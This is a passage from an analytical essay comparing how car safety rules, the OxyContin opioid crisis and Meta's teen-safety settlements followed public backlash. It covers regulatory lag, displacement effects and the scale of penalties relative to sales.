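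Publicity about crash tests also changed cars. IIHS's *Lives saved through the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's crashworthiness ratings program* estimates that insurers' published ratings saved 48,352 lives between 1999 and 2024.

### Safer cars and riskier driving

Kahane's method assumes that the same crashes would have happened in less safe cars. The economist Sam Peltzman had challenged that assumption in 1975. He argued that drivers trade some risk for a faster trip, so a car that makes crashes less deadly encourages them to drive faster or less carefully. This would offset some of the benefit and leave pedestrians, who have no belt or air bag, worse off.

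Peltzman (1975), *Regulation of Automobile Safety*, used trends from before the 1966 act to predict what later death rates would have been without it, and found that total deaths were about as high as predicted. He interpreted the evidence as broadly consistent with drivers taking more risks. Robertson (1977), *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"*, pointed to other researchers' findings that seat belts and the new designs had substantially reduced deaths. Crandall and Graham (1984), *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, also studied trends over time and found some riskier driving, but its effect appeared to be much smaller than the protection from the devices.

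Peltzman's data also ended too early, in 1972, when many cars on the road predated the standards. Kahane's figures imply that safety equipment prevented only about 5 percent of the deaths that would otherwise have occurred in cars that year. An effect that small is hard to detect in national totals, which also depend on income, alcohol and the number of teenage drivers. Pedestrian deaths fell by about half between 1979 and 2009, as belts and air bags spread, which suggests that safer cars did not make drivers much more dangerous to others, although less walking may explain part of the fall.

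The weaker claim, that drivers offset some of the benefit by taking more risks, has better support. Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't* cites studies in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely, and in which stock-car racers had more accidents but almost no serious injuries after a head restraint became compulsory. A review by Science Serving Society measures the response with a number, f, where the actual change in safety equals the expected change times (1 + f). If engineers expect 10 percent fewer deaths and f is −0.3, deaths fall by 7 percent. Measured values of f vary widely. Drivers probably respond more to brakes, which they can feel, than to a collapsible steering column, which they don't notice.

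### Speed, size and the number of cars

No American safety rule has tried to limit how many cars people own or how far they drive, and none has stopped ordinary cars from going faster than the law allows. The national 55-mile-per-hour limit of 1974 was mainly meant to save fuel, and Congress repealed it in 1995. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that would have required new cars to beep at drivers going more than 10 miles per hour over the limit, a much weaker measure than the Cincinnati petitioners had sought a century earlier.

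Vehicles have also grown. Light trucks, which include SUVs and pickups, now make up about four-fifths of new American sales. *Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State* (Jackson, Raymond and Macek, 2026) cites research linking tall, blunt front ends to a 43.6 percent higher risk of death for struck pedestrians, compared with low, sloped ones. Federal records show that pedestrian deaths rose from 5,494 in 2015 to 7,593 in 2022, then fell to 7,080 in 2024. Over the decade, the pedestrian share of all road deaths rose from 15.5 to 18 percent. Bigger vehicles are only part of the explanation, along with distraction and faster roads.

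The trend has recently improved. Jackson and colleagues project from state reports, which count slightly differently, that 6,732 pedestrians died in 2025, 7 percent fewer than in 2024 but still 5 percent more than in 2019. Streetsblog California's *Pedestrian Fatalities Drop Again But More Needs to Be Done* (2026) reports that deaths inside cars are falling much faster. Automatic brakes may be helping pedestrians. Axios' *Car safety tech cuts crashes, insurance claims* (2026) reports that they reduce pedestrian crashes by 27 percent but work less well at night, when most pedestrian deaths happen.

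### Cruise

Regulators acted much faster against driverless cars. On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a company controlled by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then pulled toward the curb, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. On October 24, California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had not shown it the video of the dragging, but Cruise disputed this.

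Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide within days, and its chief executive resigned in November. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

California could act against Cruise in 22 days because a driverless taxi needs a permit, a form of before-sale approval, and the state did not have to prove its case first. Cruise also had little political protection. It was losing billions of dollars and had few customers, so its collapse is weak evidence about whether backlash can stop a profitable product. Volkswagen, an established and profitable company, kept selling cars after its diesel-emissions fraud.

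The suspension ended one company's business but did not slow the technology for long. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, kept its permits and was providing about 400,000 rides a week by early 2026. Tesla began its own service in Texas in 2025. The clearest lesson for both companies was to be open with regulators after a crash. That may improve safety, but neither company had to shrink.

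### The five questions for cars

The lag between harm and regulation was about 45 years if measured from the deaths of the early 1920s to the first federal design standards in 1968. It was closer to 15 if measured from the crash research of the 1950s, which is fairer to the carmakers because nobody in 1923 knew how to build a car that protected its passengers. But people in 1923 did know that speed killed pedestrians, and the lag in regulating that danger has not ended.

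The car changed a great deal on the inside. Its top speed and weight were left to buyers and manufacturers.

Road deaths per mile driven fell sharply, but total deaths barely changed. Crashes killed 36,399 Americans in 1960 and, according to Smart Cities Dive, 36,640 in 2025, when people drove more than four times as far.

Sales and profits held up well. Simons and colleagues estimate the cost of the safety equipment, including the extra fuel to carry its weight, at just over $1 trillion over 52 years, and car buyers paid it. Every manufacturer faced the same requirements, so none could undercut the others by leaving the equipment out.

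Some of the harm moved to vehicles that were regulated later. The requirement for automatic restraints began to cover light trucks in September 1994, eight years after cars, while Americans were switching from cars to light trucks. People outside the vehicle gained least, and the vehicles they face are now taller and heavier.

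## Case history: prescription opioids

Companies could sell cigarettes, leaded gasoline and cars without first showing any agency that they were safe. OxyContin, a strong prescription painkiller, needed approval from the FDA, which granted it in 1995. The drug nevertheless helped start an opioid epidemic that has killed more than 900,000 Americans since 1999, according to *OxyContin maker Purdue Pharma set to dissolve after judge approves its criminal sentence* (Mulvihill, 2026).

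Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, later pleaded guilty to federal crimes, made its pills harder to crush and went bankrupt. But annual sales were much higher three years after the first plea than a few years before it, and the new pill led many users to switch to heroin. Before OxyContin existed, five states had already adopted the rule with the best evidence of saving lives.

### How Purdue sold OxyContin

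OxyContin contains oxycodone, an opioid that doctors have used since 1917. Each pill holds a large dose and releases it over 12 hours, but anyone who crushed or dissolved the original pill got the whole dose at once.

Doctors had mostly reserved opioids for cancer pain and pain after surgery. By the mid-1990s some pain specialists wanted them used for chronic pain too, and Purdue, owned by the Sackler family, sent sales staff to tell family doctors that addiction was rare. The company relied heavily on a letter of about 100 words that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had printed in 1980. It reported four cases of addiction among 11,882 patients who received at least one dose of an opioid, which is weak evidence about the risk for people who take one every day for years.

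The original FDA-approved label stated that slow absorption "is believed to reduce the abuse liability of a drug", and Purdue built its early marketing on that sentence. The FDA required a more cautious label in 2001, after reports of widespread abuse.

### The triplicate states

In 1996 California, Idaho, Illinois, New York and Texas required doctors to write prescriptions for the most tightly controlled drugs on a state form with three copies. The doctor and the pharmacy each kept one, and the third went to a state agency that looked for suspicious prescribing. California had started its program in 1939.

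In 1995, Purdue's consultants asked doctors about OxyContin and found that those in triplicate states disliked the paperwork and the thought of officials questioning their judgment. The consultants advised that "the product should only be positioned to physicians in non-triplicate states". Marketplace's *A new piece of the opioid crisis origin story revealed* reports that researchers learned of this advice after journalists obtained the consultants' report from court files. Purdue also set aside $750,000 in its 1999 budget to influence the rules on opioid prescribing in triplicate states.

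Alpert, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Origins of the Opioid Crisis and Its Enduring Impacts*, used the forms as a natural experiment. Before 1996, overdose deaths were somewhat more common in the five triplicate states than elsewhere, but the trends were similar. They should have stayed similar if OxyContin had made no difference. But pharmacies and other buyers in the other states received more than 2.5 times as much OxyContin per person in 2000 as those in the triplicate states, and the other states' overdose death rates overtook those of the triplicate states.

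In 1996–2000, for example, the other states had 5.5 overdose deaths a year per 100,000 people. They would have had 4.2 if their rate had changed by as much as the triplicate states' rate did. The difference of 1.3 is the estimated effect of greater exposure to OxyContin.

| Period | Extra overdose deaths per 100,000 people a year | Increase over the expected rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 1.3 | 31% |
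| 2001–2010 | 4.5 | 68% |
| 2011–2017 | 7.8 | 76% |

If the other states had required the forms in 1996, they would have had 34 percent fewer overdose deaths and 45 percent fewer opioid overdose deaths over the whole period.

Five states are a small group, and four of them are among the country's largest, so something else about them might explain the gap. The estimates grew when the researchers compared those four with only the four largest other states. They also tried every set of five other states, and none had such slow growth in deaths in all three periods. Hydrocodone, a similar opioid that did not require the forms at the time, sold equally well in both groups, so a general difference in attitudes to painkillers is unlikely to explain the gap.

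Fentanyl, a much stronger opioid, is a better reason to be cautious about the last row of the table. It spread first through the powdered heroin common in the East, and California, Idaho and Texas are in the West. But the gap was already large before fentanyl arrived, and it remained when the researchers compared states within the same region.

All five states had dropped the forms by 2004, yet their death rates stayed low. Alpert, Evans and colleagues attribute this to marketing. Purdue's sales staff concentrated on doctors who already prescribed the most opioids, so states that started with few prescriptions kept getting fewer visits. Michigan and Indiana had ended their own triplicate programs in 1994, and their deaths then rose about as fast as in states that had never had one. This is good evidence that the forms mattered because they were in force when OxyContin launched. The evidence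 for the marketing explanation is limited to those two states and Purdue's plans, because no state-by-state record of its early spending is available.

The forms also had a drawback that the study does not measure. In 2001 only 58 percent of California's doctors had requested them, so the rest could not prescribe the strongest painkillers, even to patients who needed them.

### Sales after the 2007 plea

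OxyContin's annual sales rose from $48 million in 1996 to $1.1 billion in 2000 and about $1.5 billion by 2003. In May 2007 Purdue admitted in federal court that it had marketed the drug, with intent to mislead, as less addictive than other painkillers. It paid just over $600 million. Three executives pleaded guilty to misdemeanors, and none went to prison.

By 2010 sales had reached $3.1 billion a year. The payment was equal to about ten weeks of sales at that rate.

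Some of Purdue's growth after its 2007 plea was business it won back from two competitors, which had begun selling generic versions of OxyContin during a patent dispute and withdrew them by March of that year. But Purdue's later conduct did not suggest that the plea had made it more careful. From 2010 to 2013 it told its sales staff to focus on the 30 percent of doctors who prescribed the most opioids. When it pleaded guilty again in 2020, it admitted paying doctors through a speakers' program to prescribe its drugs and paying a medical records company to send doctors information that encouraged more prescriptions.

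### The pill that was harder to crush

In August 2010 Purdue stopped shipping the original OxyContin and replaced it with a pill that turned gummy when crushed, which made it much harder to snort or inject. Graham, de New and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the OxyContin Reformulation*, write that Purdue made the change because regulators were worried about misuse and its patent was about to expire. Public concern therefore probably contributed to the new pill, but Purdue also had a commercial motive.

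The pill worked as designed. Oxycodone use stopped growing, and several studies found less misuse of OxyContin. Heroin deaths then roughly quadrupled in four years.

Evans, Lieber and Power (2018), in *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, tested whether the new pill was responsible. For each month from 2009 to 2011, they fitted one curve to the data before it and another to the data after it, then chose the month where the trend changed most clearly. For heroin deaths, that month was September 2010, the month after the switch. The trend in oxycodone shipments changed in the same quarter, while none of the seven other opioids that the government tracks showed a significant downturn.

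They then sorted states into four groups by their oxycodone supply and heroin deaths before the switch. Heroin deaths rose in all four groups, and fastest where both figures had been high, because those states had many people dependent on pills and plenty of heroin for sale. Combined deaths from heroin and other opioids did not fall in those states. In the other three groups, the combined rate grew more slowly after 2010.

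Evans and colleagues could not detect a change in the national trend of combined opioid and heroin deaths. They conclude that one heroin death replaced each opioid death that the new pill prevented, but their result is also consistent with a modest rise or fall in combined deaths.

Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, instead compared states by how common OxyContin misuse had been before 2010 and found that heroin deaths later rose most where it had been most common. According to Graham and colleagues, Alpert's team estimated that this earlier misuse accounted for as much as 80 percent of the growth in heroin deaths from 2010 to 2013.

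Deaths could rise this much even if only a small minority of people who misused painkillers switched to heroin. Evans and colleagues estimate that about 0.5 percent of heroin users die of an overdose each year, compared with 0.15 percent of people who misuse pain pills.

### Other explanations for the rise in heroin deaths

Heroin was becoming easier to get in any case. Its price per pure gram, adjusted for inflation, fell from more than $3,000 in 1981 to under $500 in 2012, and Mexican suppliers were moving into suburbs and small towns. In *New Study Shows Increased Heroin Availability at Root of Heroin Crisis*, Blake cites an article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* to argue that heroin supply, not limits on painkillers, drove the deaths. *The effects of opioid policy changes on transitions from prescription opioids* also reports that some research found people were moving from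 pills to heroin before 2010. Cheap heroin explains why so many people could switch, but a decades-long fall in price cannot easily explain a sudden change in one month.

Florida's crackdown on "pill mills", its loosely regulated pain clinics, is a more serious rival explanation for the rise in heroin deaths. The clinics attracted buyers from much of the eastern United States, and the state received a quarter of all oxycodone shipments in 2009. But most of the crackdown took effect in the second half of 2011, about a year after heroin deaths began to climb. Between August 2010 and the end of 2014, those deaths rose 4.5-fold in the states that probably relied on Florida's clinics and 3.5-fold in the rest. Evans and colleagues therefore estimate that the crackdown explains at most a quarter of the increase in the first group.

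Both studies of the new pill also missed a legal substitute, Opana ER, a similar slow-release opioid that users could still crush. Its sales roughly doubled in the 18 months after OxyContin changed, offsetting about 41 percent of the decline in OxyContin. When Opana's maker, Endo, changed its own pill in 2012, states where Opana had been popular had a second wave of heroin deaths. Graham and colleagues estimate that without the shift to Opana, growth in heroin deaths from 2009 to 2016 would have been up to a third lower in states with the same initial use of OxyContin.

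The FDA's outside advisers later reviewed four studies that Purdue submitted to defend the new pill. They voted 26 to 2 to reject the idea that it had meaningfully reduced overall abuse or overdoses, according to Public Citizen's Worst Pills, Best Pills.

### Why the forms did more than the new pill

The triplicate forms and the new pill both made OxyContin harder to misuse, but the forms were in place before anyone had become dependent on the drug, and they kept it from spreading widely. By 2010 many people already needed opioids every day, and a less convenient pill did not remove that need. Selling the new pill from the beginning might have prevented much of the damage, although nobody can test this.

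Lawmakers required the forms for a whole class of addictive drugs, without OxyContin in mind and without needing a scandal about it. The 2010 change applied only to OxyContin, so users could buy Opana in an easily crushed form for another 18 months.

### Patients in pain

Doctors also began prescribing fewer opioids as the public learned about the deaths. American pharmacies filled about 255 million opioid prescriptions in 2012 and about 142 million in 2020, according to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Fewer new patients became dependent as a result, but the decline affected people who had taken the drugs for years differently.

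In 2016 the CDC advised doctors to be wary of high daily doses. Insurers, pharmacies and some states turned the advice into fixed limits, and some doctors abruptly cut the doses of long-term patients. The FDA warned in 2019 that sudden cuts had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide, and the CDC replaced its guideline with a more flexible one in 2022.

Balestra, Liebert and colleagues (2021), in *Behavioral Responses to Supply-Side Drug Policy During the Opioid Epidemic*, studied how doctors and patients responded to state databases that let doctors see a patient's earlier prescriptions. Doctors prescribed opioids to fewer people but didn't change the dose or duration for those they continued to treat. Some long-term users who lost their supply found doctors in other states, and others turned to heroin. The resulting heroin overdoses offset the reduction in deaths and hospital stays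 from prescription opioids.

The evidence on patients after surgery is thinner. An article in Reason, a libertarian magazine, quotes a critic who complains that fear of addiction has pushed surgeons toward intravenous acetaminophen and cites research that the drug does not control pain after an operation. The earlier enthusiasm for opioids clearly harmed some patients and the later caution clearly harmed others, but none of this research compares the numbers.

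### Fentanyl and the death toll

Opioid overdoses killed 8,050 Americans in 1999 and 80,411 in 2021. The CDC's provisional count for 2024 is about 55,000, roughly 30 percent below the 2023 total.

Fentanyl, which is about 50 times stronger than heroin, began to appear widely in the illegal supply in 2013 and now causes most of these deaths. This makes it hard to say how many to attribute to OxyContin. Many people who died had started with prescription pills and were using heroin by the time dealers began mixing fentanyl into it. Without fentanyl, the same number of people might have become addicted, but far fewer would have died. Other victims are too young to have used the original OxyContin.

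Fentanyl also makes later policies hard to judge. Deaths rose while prescriptions fell, so a rule that prevented some addictions can look like a failure. The 2024 decline in deaths is hard to interpret too, because wider use of the overdose-reversal drug naloxone, changes in the fentanyl supply and a shrinking number of people at risk may all have contributed.

### What the companies and the Sacklers paid

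The largest settlements were with companies other than Purdue. In July 2021 Johnson & Johnson and the three biggest American drug wholesalers agreed to pay up to $26 billion over as long as 18 years. The wholesalers' share was about $1.2 billion a year, compared with combined annual revenue of around $600 billion. Wholesalers keep only a small part of their revenue as profit, so the payments were a larger share of their profit than of their revenue. Opioid settlements now total more than $50 billion, most of it meant for treatment and prevention.

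Purdue filed for bankruptcy in September 2019. The Supreme Court rejected an earlier plan in June 2024 because it would have protected the Sacklers from lawsuits by people who had not agreed to give up their claims. Under the new plan, creditors can keep their right to sue if they accept a smaller payment. A federal judge sentenced Purdue in its criminal case on April 28, 2026, and the new plan took effect on May 1, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces $7.4 Billion Purdue Pharma and Sackler Family Opioid Settlement* (2026).

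OxyContin's worldwide sales had reached about $35 billion by 2018, which gives a scale for Purdue's penalties.

| Case | Announced amount | Amount to be paid | Share of $35 billion in sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 plea | just over $0.6 billion | just over $0.6 billion | 2% |
| 2020 plea | $8.3 billion | $0.225 billion | less than 1% |
| 2026 bankruptcy plan | $7.4 billion | $7.4 billion over 15 years | 21% |

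The government gave up most of the 2020 penalty so that more money would go to the states, local governments and others suing Purdue. The sums are large compared with most corporate penalties, but they came late, and the delay formula shows how much the delay matters. Members of the Sackler family received about $10.7 billion from Purdue between 2008 and 2018, after the first plea. They say nearly half went to taxes on the company's behalf.

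If the family kept $5.5 billion, received it in 2013 on average, and earned 5 percent a year, it would have had about $10.4 billion by 2026. Its share of the settlement is at least $6.5 billion, but it pays in installments, which are worth about $5.1 billion in 2026 at the same interest rate if the later ones are spread evenly through 2040. On these assumptions, the family would keep about half the money, not counting anything it received before 2008. When Judge Madeline Cox Arleo asked why the family had 15 years to pay, lawyers told her that it had to sell other businesses first. She was not convinced: "They'd rather pay it from future money than pay it now."

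Individual victims are to receive about $8,000 to $16,000 each. The plan sets aside roughly $850 million for them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Purdue Pharma Gets Court Nod for Bankruptcy Exit, Sackler Deal*. Lawyers and other professionals have earned more than that from the case, at least $1 billion. Some victims may get nothing because they cannot find prescription records from more than 20 years ago.

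Prosecutors charged only the company in the 2020 case. Arleo said that she had sent drug dealers to prison for selling OxyContin, but that the people who started the epidemic would not serve a sentence.

### Lag, sales and displacement

The lag was about 11 years if measured from the reports of abuse in 2000 to Florida's pain clinic laws of 2011, which reduced the harm from prescription opioids in that state. The 2010 pill does not count as a binding rule because Purdue introduced it voluntarily. The five triplicate states had no lag because their rule came before the drug.

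A redesigned OxyContin pill introduced in 2010 reduced snorting and injecting, but total opioid deaths kept rising for more than a decade.

Sales grew for years after the harm became public, and the first penalty did little to slow them. The eventual constraint was much stronger than the one on cigarette makers, whose 1998 settlement left them in business. Purdue no longer exists, and the Sacklers may not sell opioids in the United States. A new company, Knoa Pharma, still makes Purdue's drugs, but it may not market opioids, and an independent monitor oversees it. The marketing ban came 30 years after OxyContin's launch and ended the practice that had done most to spread the drug.

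Displacement was worse than in any of the earlier cases. Many people who lost access to OxyContin moved to Opana, heroin and eventually fentanyl, which were more dangerous than the drug they replaced, whereas drivers who lost leaded gasoline could switch to unleaded.

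## Case history: social media

Unlike Purdue's OxyContin, Facebook and Instagram did not need federal approval before launch, and because they are free, price did not limit their growth. The public has turned against their owner twice. The first backlash, in 2018, was over personal data. The company, then called Facebook and renamed Meta in 2021, kept growing and paid a fine worth less than a month's revenue. The second, which began in 2021, was over harm to teenagers. After a series of trials in 2026, Meta accepted court-enforced limits on how long teenagers can use its apps, but the main limits do not have to start until February 2027.

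### Cambridge Analytica

In March 2018 newspapers reported that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users without their knowledge. The data came from a personality quiz that about 270,000 people installed. Facebook's rules at the time let the quiz's maker collect data about their friends too, and Facebook later estimated that the data covered up to 87 million people.

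Calls to delete Facebook spread online, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, spent two days answering questions in Congress. The share price fell about 18 percent in eleven days. In a Pew Research Center survey a few weeks later, 26 percent of American users said they had deleted the app from their phones in the past year. But the number of people in the United States and Canada who used Facebook each day stayed at about 185 million throughout 2018, so many of those who deleted the app evidently came back or used the website instead.

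| | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users in December | 2.13 billion | 2.32 billion | 2.50 billion |
| Revenue | $40.7 billion | $55.8 billion | $70.7 billion |
| Share price at year end | $176 | $131 | $205 |

Facebook's shares regained their pre-scandal price of $185 by May 2018. They fell again in July, losing 19 percent in a day after the company forecast slower growth and higher costs. Some of those costs were for privacy and security, so the scandal may have contributed, but the company also blamed exchange rates and a shift to formats that earned less. By the end of 2019 the shares were 11 percent above their pre-scandal price, a slightly smaller gain than the wider market's.

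In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) fined Facebook $5 billion, by far the largest privacy penalty it had ever imposed. The FTC could do so because Facebook had broken an order the company accepted in 2012, after an earlier privacy dispute. Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement, partly because it did not restrict the company's advertising business. Facebook's shares rose on the day the press first reported the amount.

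Privacy law also changed in Europe and California in 2018, but the scandal affected only California's. The EU had adopted the General Data Protection Regulation in 2016, and it took effect in May 2018. It lets people see and delete their data and allows fines of up to 4 percent of a company's worldwide revenue. Facebook lost about 4 million daily users in Europe that summer and blamed the regulation, but it had regained them by the end of the year.

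In California a property developer, Alastair Mactaggart, had already drafted a privacy measure for the November ballot. Facebook helped fund the campaign against it until April 2018, when the scandal made its opposition awkward. In June legislators passed a compromise within a week so that Mactaggart would withdraw the measure. As in Kingdon's account, the scandal helped a proposal that had already been drafted. Californians can now see and delete their data and stop companies from selling it. But Facebook mostly uses data to target advertisements itself, so the law did not threaten its main business.

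Public anger did not end the practice behind the scandal either, since Facebook had already stopped apps from collecting friends' data by 2015, before the scandal broke. The change that hurt its advertising most came from Apple, which in 2021 began requiring apps to ask iPhone users for permission to track them. Meta estimated that this would cost it about $10 billion of revenue in 2022, twice the FTC's fine.

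Meta still faces new penalties over Cambridge Analytica. It settled a class action by users for $725 million, according to Rosenblatt (2023), and agreed in August 2026 to pay 48 states $459 million. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay $25 billion, about four times the other three payments combined, after a jury found that it had misled people about privacy, according to The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026). Meta plans to appeal, according to Katz's *Meta Hit With $25 Billion Fine in Cambridge Analytica Privacy Case* (2026).

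### The Haugen documents

In September 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* began publishing internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, had copied. According to a 2019 slide, Instagram made body image issues worse for one in three teenage girls. The company replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries, and that on 11 other problems, such as loneliness, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than hurt. Haugen appeared on *60 Minutes* and testified to the Senate, and Facebook suspended its plans for a version of Instagram for children under 13.

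Congress did not pass a law. The Senate approved the Kids Online Safety Act by 91 votes to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that session, partly because some Republicans feared it would lead to censorship. State attorneys general sued instead. They had begun a joint investigation in 2021, according to the Wisconsin Department of Justice.

Meta added safety features that seem mostly cosmetic. PBS reports that few teenagers at first used one of them, a reminder to take a break, and that they could still swipe it away after Meta turned it on by default. PBS also reports that researchers found many of Meta's earlier protections ineffective.

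### The trials of 2026

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, protects online companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. The new lawsuits therefore targeted the design of the apps and Meta's public statements about safety, an approach some states have also used against chatbot makers. In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts ruled that Section 230 did not block the state's design claims.

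Two juries had already found against Meta by then. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *New Mexico jury says Meta harms children's mental health and safety* (2026) reports that jurors there decided on March 24 that Meta had knowingly harmed children and concealed what it knew about sexual exploitation on its platforms. They counted 75,000 violations at $5,000 each, for a total of $375 million. The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of one young woman and awarded $6 million.

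In August the New Mexico judge added $567 million to address the harm and capped use by people under 18 at 90 hours a month, about three hours a day. The judge also ruled that federal children's privacy law prevented the court from ordering age checks on children under 13, because the checks would collect their data, according to Michigan Public's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M* (2026).

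The largest case, brought by a coalition of states, went to trial in Oakland, California, on August 18. Former employees testified that Meta's own research had found more harm than the company admitted. On August 26, before Zuckerberg was due to testify, Meta settled without admitting wrongdoing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal within hours, according to Michigan Public's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

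### The terms of the settlement

The agreement covers 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Texas made a separate deal worth more than $1 billion, according to JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026). New Mexico and Florida stayed out, and Florida plans to take Meta to trial.

PPC Land (2026), a trade publication on digital advertising, compared the court documents with the public announcements. By default, users aged 13 to 17 will lose access to Instagram and Facebook after two hours a day and between midnight and 6 a.m., but can still send messages. Meta must also hide like counts from them, mute notifications at night and during school hours, ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, and offer a chronological feed. Only a parent can relax the time limits or show the like counts. Videos of 22 minutes or longer do not count toward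 the daily limit, which gives Meta a reason to steer teenagers toward them.

Some terms become stricter if Meta's main rivals accept similar ones.

| | Meta alone | If Snap, TikTok and YouTube all join |
|---|---|---|
| Daily limit | 2 hours across both apps | 1 hour per app, 2 hours in total |
| Night block | Midnight to 6 a.m. | 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. |
| Duration of time limits | 5 years | 10 years |
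| Payments to the states | $12.2 billion | $17.2 billion |

The states announced a maximum of $17.1 billion. Meta puts the part that depends on rivals at about $5.3 billion, which appears to include Texas, while the schedules in the main agreement list $5.0 billion. That money is released only if the rivals also take on comparable payments.

An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance and publish a summary of each report, but the full reports will probably stay confidential. In *Assessing the Landmark Meta Settlement* (Hendrix, 2026), Alissa Cooper of the Knight-Georgetown Institute warns that the audit could check whether Meta installed each feature without measuring whether teenagers sleep or feel any better. The agreement does not rule out such measurements, so whether they are made will depend largely on the auditor's work plan.

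### A real redesign or an affordable charge

Meta had about $201 billion in revenue and $60 billion in profit in 2025, according to EMARKETER's *Meta settlement raises the bar for teen mental health safeguards*. The maximum payment is about 8.5 percent of one year's revenue, slightly less than the FTC's 2019 penalty, which was 9 percent of 2018 revenue. Meta will pay most of it in ten installments until 2035. The guaranteed part of each installment is $1.17 billion, or about two days of revenue. At 5 percent interest, the guaranteed payments are worth about $10.3 billion today, close to the $10 billion charge Meta said it would record for the agreement.

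The argument that the settlement is a real redesign rests on its time limits, which are more unusual than the payment. Meta, which earns its income from attention, has agreed to switch its product off for part of the day, and 51 attorneys general can enforce the agreement. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor at Stanford, told NPR that legislatures would have struggled to impose some of these changes. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, argues in Bansal and Hendrix (2026), *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*, that Meta settled because damaging evidence and the prospect of a large judgment made it too risky to keep fighting.

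Critics answer that the changes do not alter the core of the product. Teenagers will still see the feed that Meta's algorithm selects to hold their attention unless they switch to the chronological one, and few users change default settings. The privacy group EPIC adds that many of the terms overlap with state laws and with protections Meta already claimed to offer. Teenagers also bring in little revenue directly. Amanda Raffoul and colleagues at Harvard estimated that Instagram earned about $4 billion from American 13- to 17-year-olds in 2022, roughly 3 percent of Meta's revenue. Meta probably values them more as future adult users.

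The best evidence on the size of the change is a research letter in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, which Spangler (2026) describes in *TikTok, YouTube, Snapchat need to sign on to teen-use deal by Meta*. Lauren Hale of Stony Brook University and her coauthors applied the settlement's rules to past records of teenagers' app use.

| Rule | Meta's apps only | All five major platforms |
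|---|---|---|
| Teenagers who would reach the two-hour limit | 7.7% | 63.1% |
| Use prevented on days over the limit | 58 minutes | 120 minutes |
| Use prevented on nights with use after midnight | 10 minutes | 37 minutes |

Meta's apps accounted for only about a fifth of the teenagers' time on the five platforms. Hale calls the estimates an outer limit because they assume that nobody gets around the rules and no parent relaxes them. The figures for Meta alone also do not account for teenagers who, locked out of Instagram, would probably open TikTok instead.

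Meta makes the same point about switching and has urged its competitors to join. If they did, it would pay about $5 billion more but would no longer lose teenagers' time to them. The states would receive that money, so they have a financial reason to pursue Meta's rivals. In *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, Keller (2026) knows of no precedent for a company paying state officials a bounty to impose rules on its competitors. Matthew Lawrence, a law professor who also spoke to Hendrix, calls the deal a "Trojan horse" because it lets Meta steer coming regulation toward rules it can accept and could make it harder for new platforms to enter the market.

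As of late November, none of Meta's three rivals had accepted the settlement's terms nationwide. *YouTube refuses to join Meta settlement on teen harms* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, rejected them in September, saying that YouTube already had adequate protections. TikTok settled with Alabama alone, three days before a trial was due to begin there. *TikTok settles lawsuit with Alabama for at least $100 million* (ABC News, 2026) describes a two-hour limit and night block similar to Meta's, but Keller judges TikTok's commitments weaker overall. The Alabama settlement could loosen Meta's, because a state that gives a rival easier terms on time limits, age checks or audits must offer Meta terms as favorable.

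### Free speech and privacy

American courts have blocked some state laws on children's use of social media because the laws restrict speech. Keller argues that the settlements get around this, since a company can agree to rules that a government could not constitutionally impose. The negotiations were private, and Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubts that users can challenge the result (Jackson 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The constitutional question is less settled than the critics imply, because on August 5 a federal judge ruled that the algorithmic feeds shown to minors are not protected speech.

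The digital rights group EFF (2026) objects most to the age checks. To find the teenagers, Meta must estimate the age of every user in the participating states and treat new users who refuse the checks as teenagers. Within two years, Meta's methods must mistake no more than 10 percent of 16- and 17-year-olds for adults, but the agreement does not limit how many adults they mistake for teenagers. Parents who supervise an account will see the usernames of everyone their child messages. EFF also fears that attorneys general could use the rules on sexual content to press Meta to hide information about abortion or sexual health.

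### How much harm researchers have shown

Health Policy Watch's *Historic Meta Settlement Mandates Safer Social Media for Youth* treats the harm as established, citing an expert panel that the European Commission appointed. In December 2023, however, a committee of the US National Academies concluded that the research did not show that social media causes changes in adolescent health across the whole population.

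The main difficulty in showing that social media harms teenagers is that unhappiness may lead them to use it more. The link between use and unhappiness is also small on average. In 2019, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analyzed surveys of more than 350,000 teenagers and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the differences in their well-being. A minority could still be severely harmed even if the average link is this small.

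Experiments avoid the first problem. In 2018 economists paid American adults to deactivate Facebook for four weeks, and the participants then reported slightly better well-being than a comparison group. But they were not teenagers, and quitting alone can have different effects from quitting with friends. A teenager who leaves Instagram while all her friends stay may be lonelier, even if the whole group would be better off without it.

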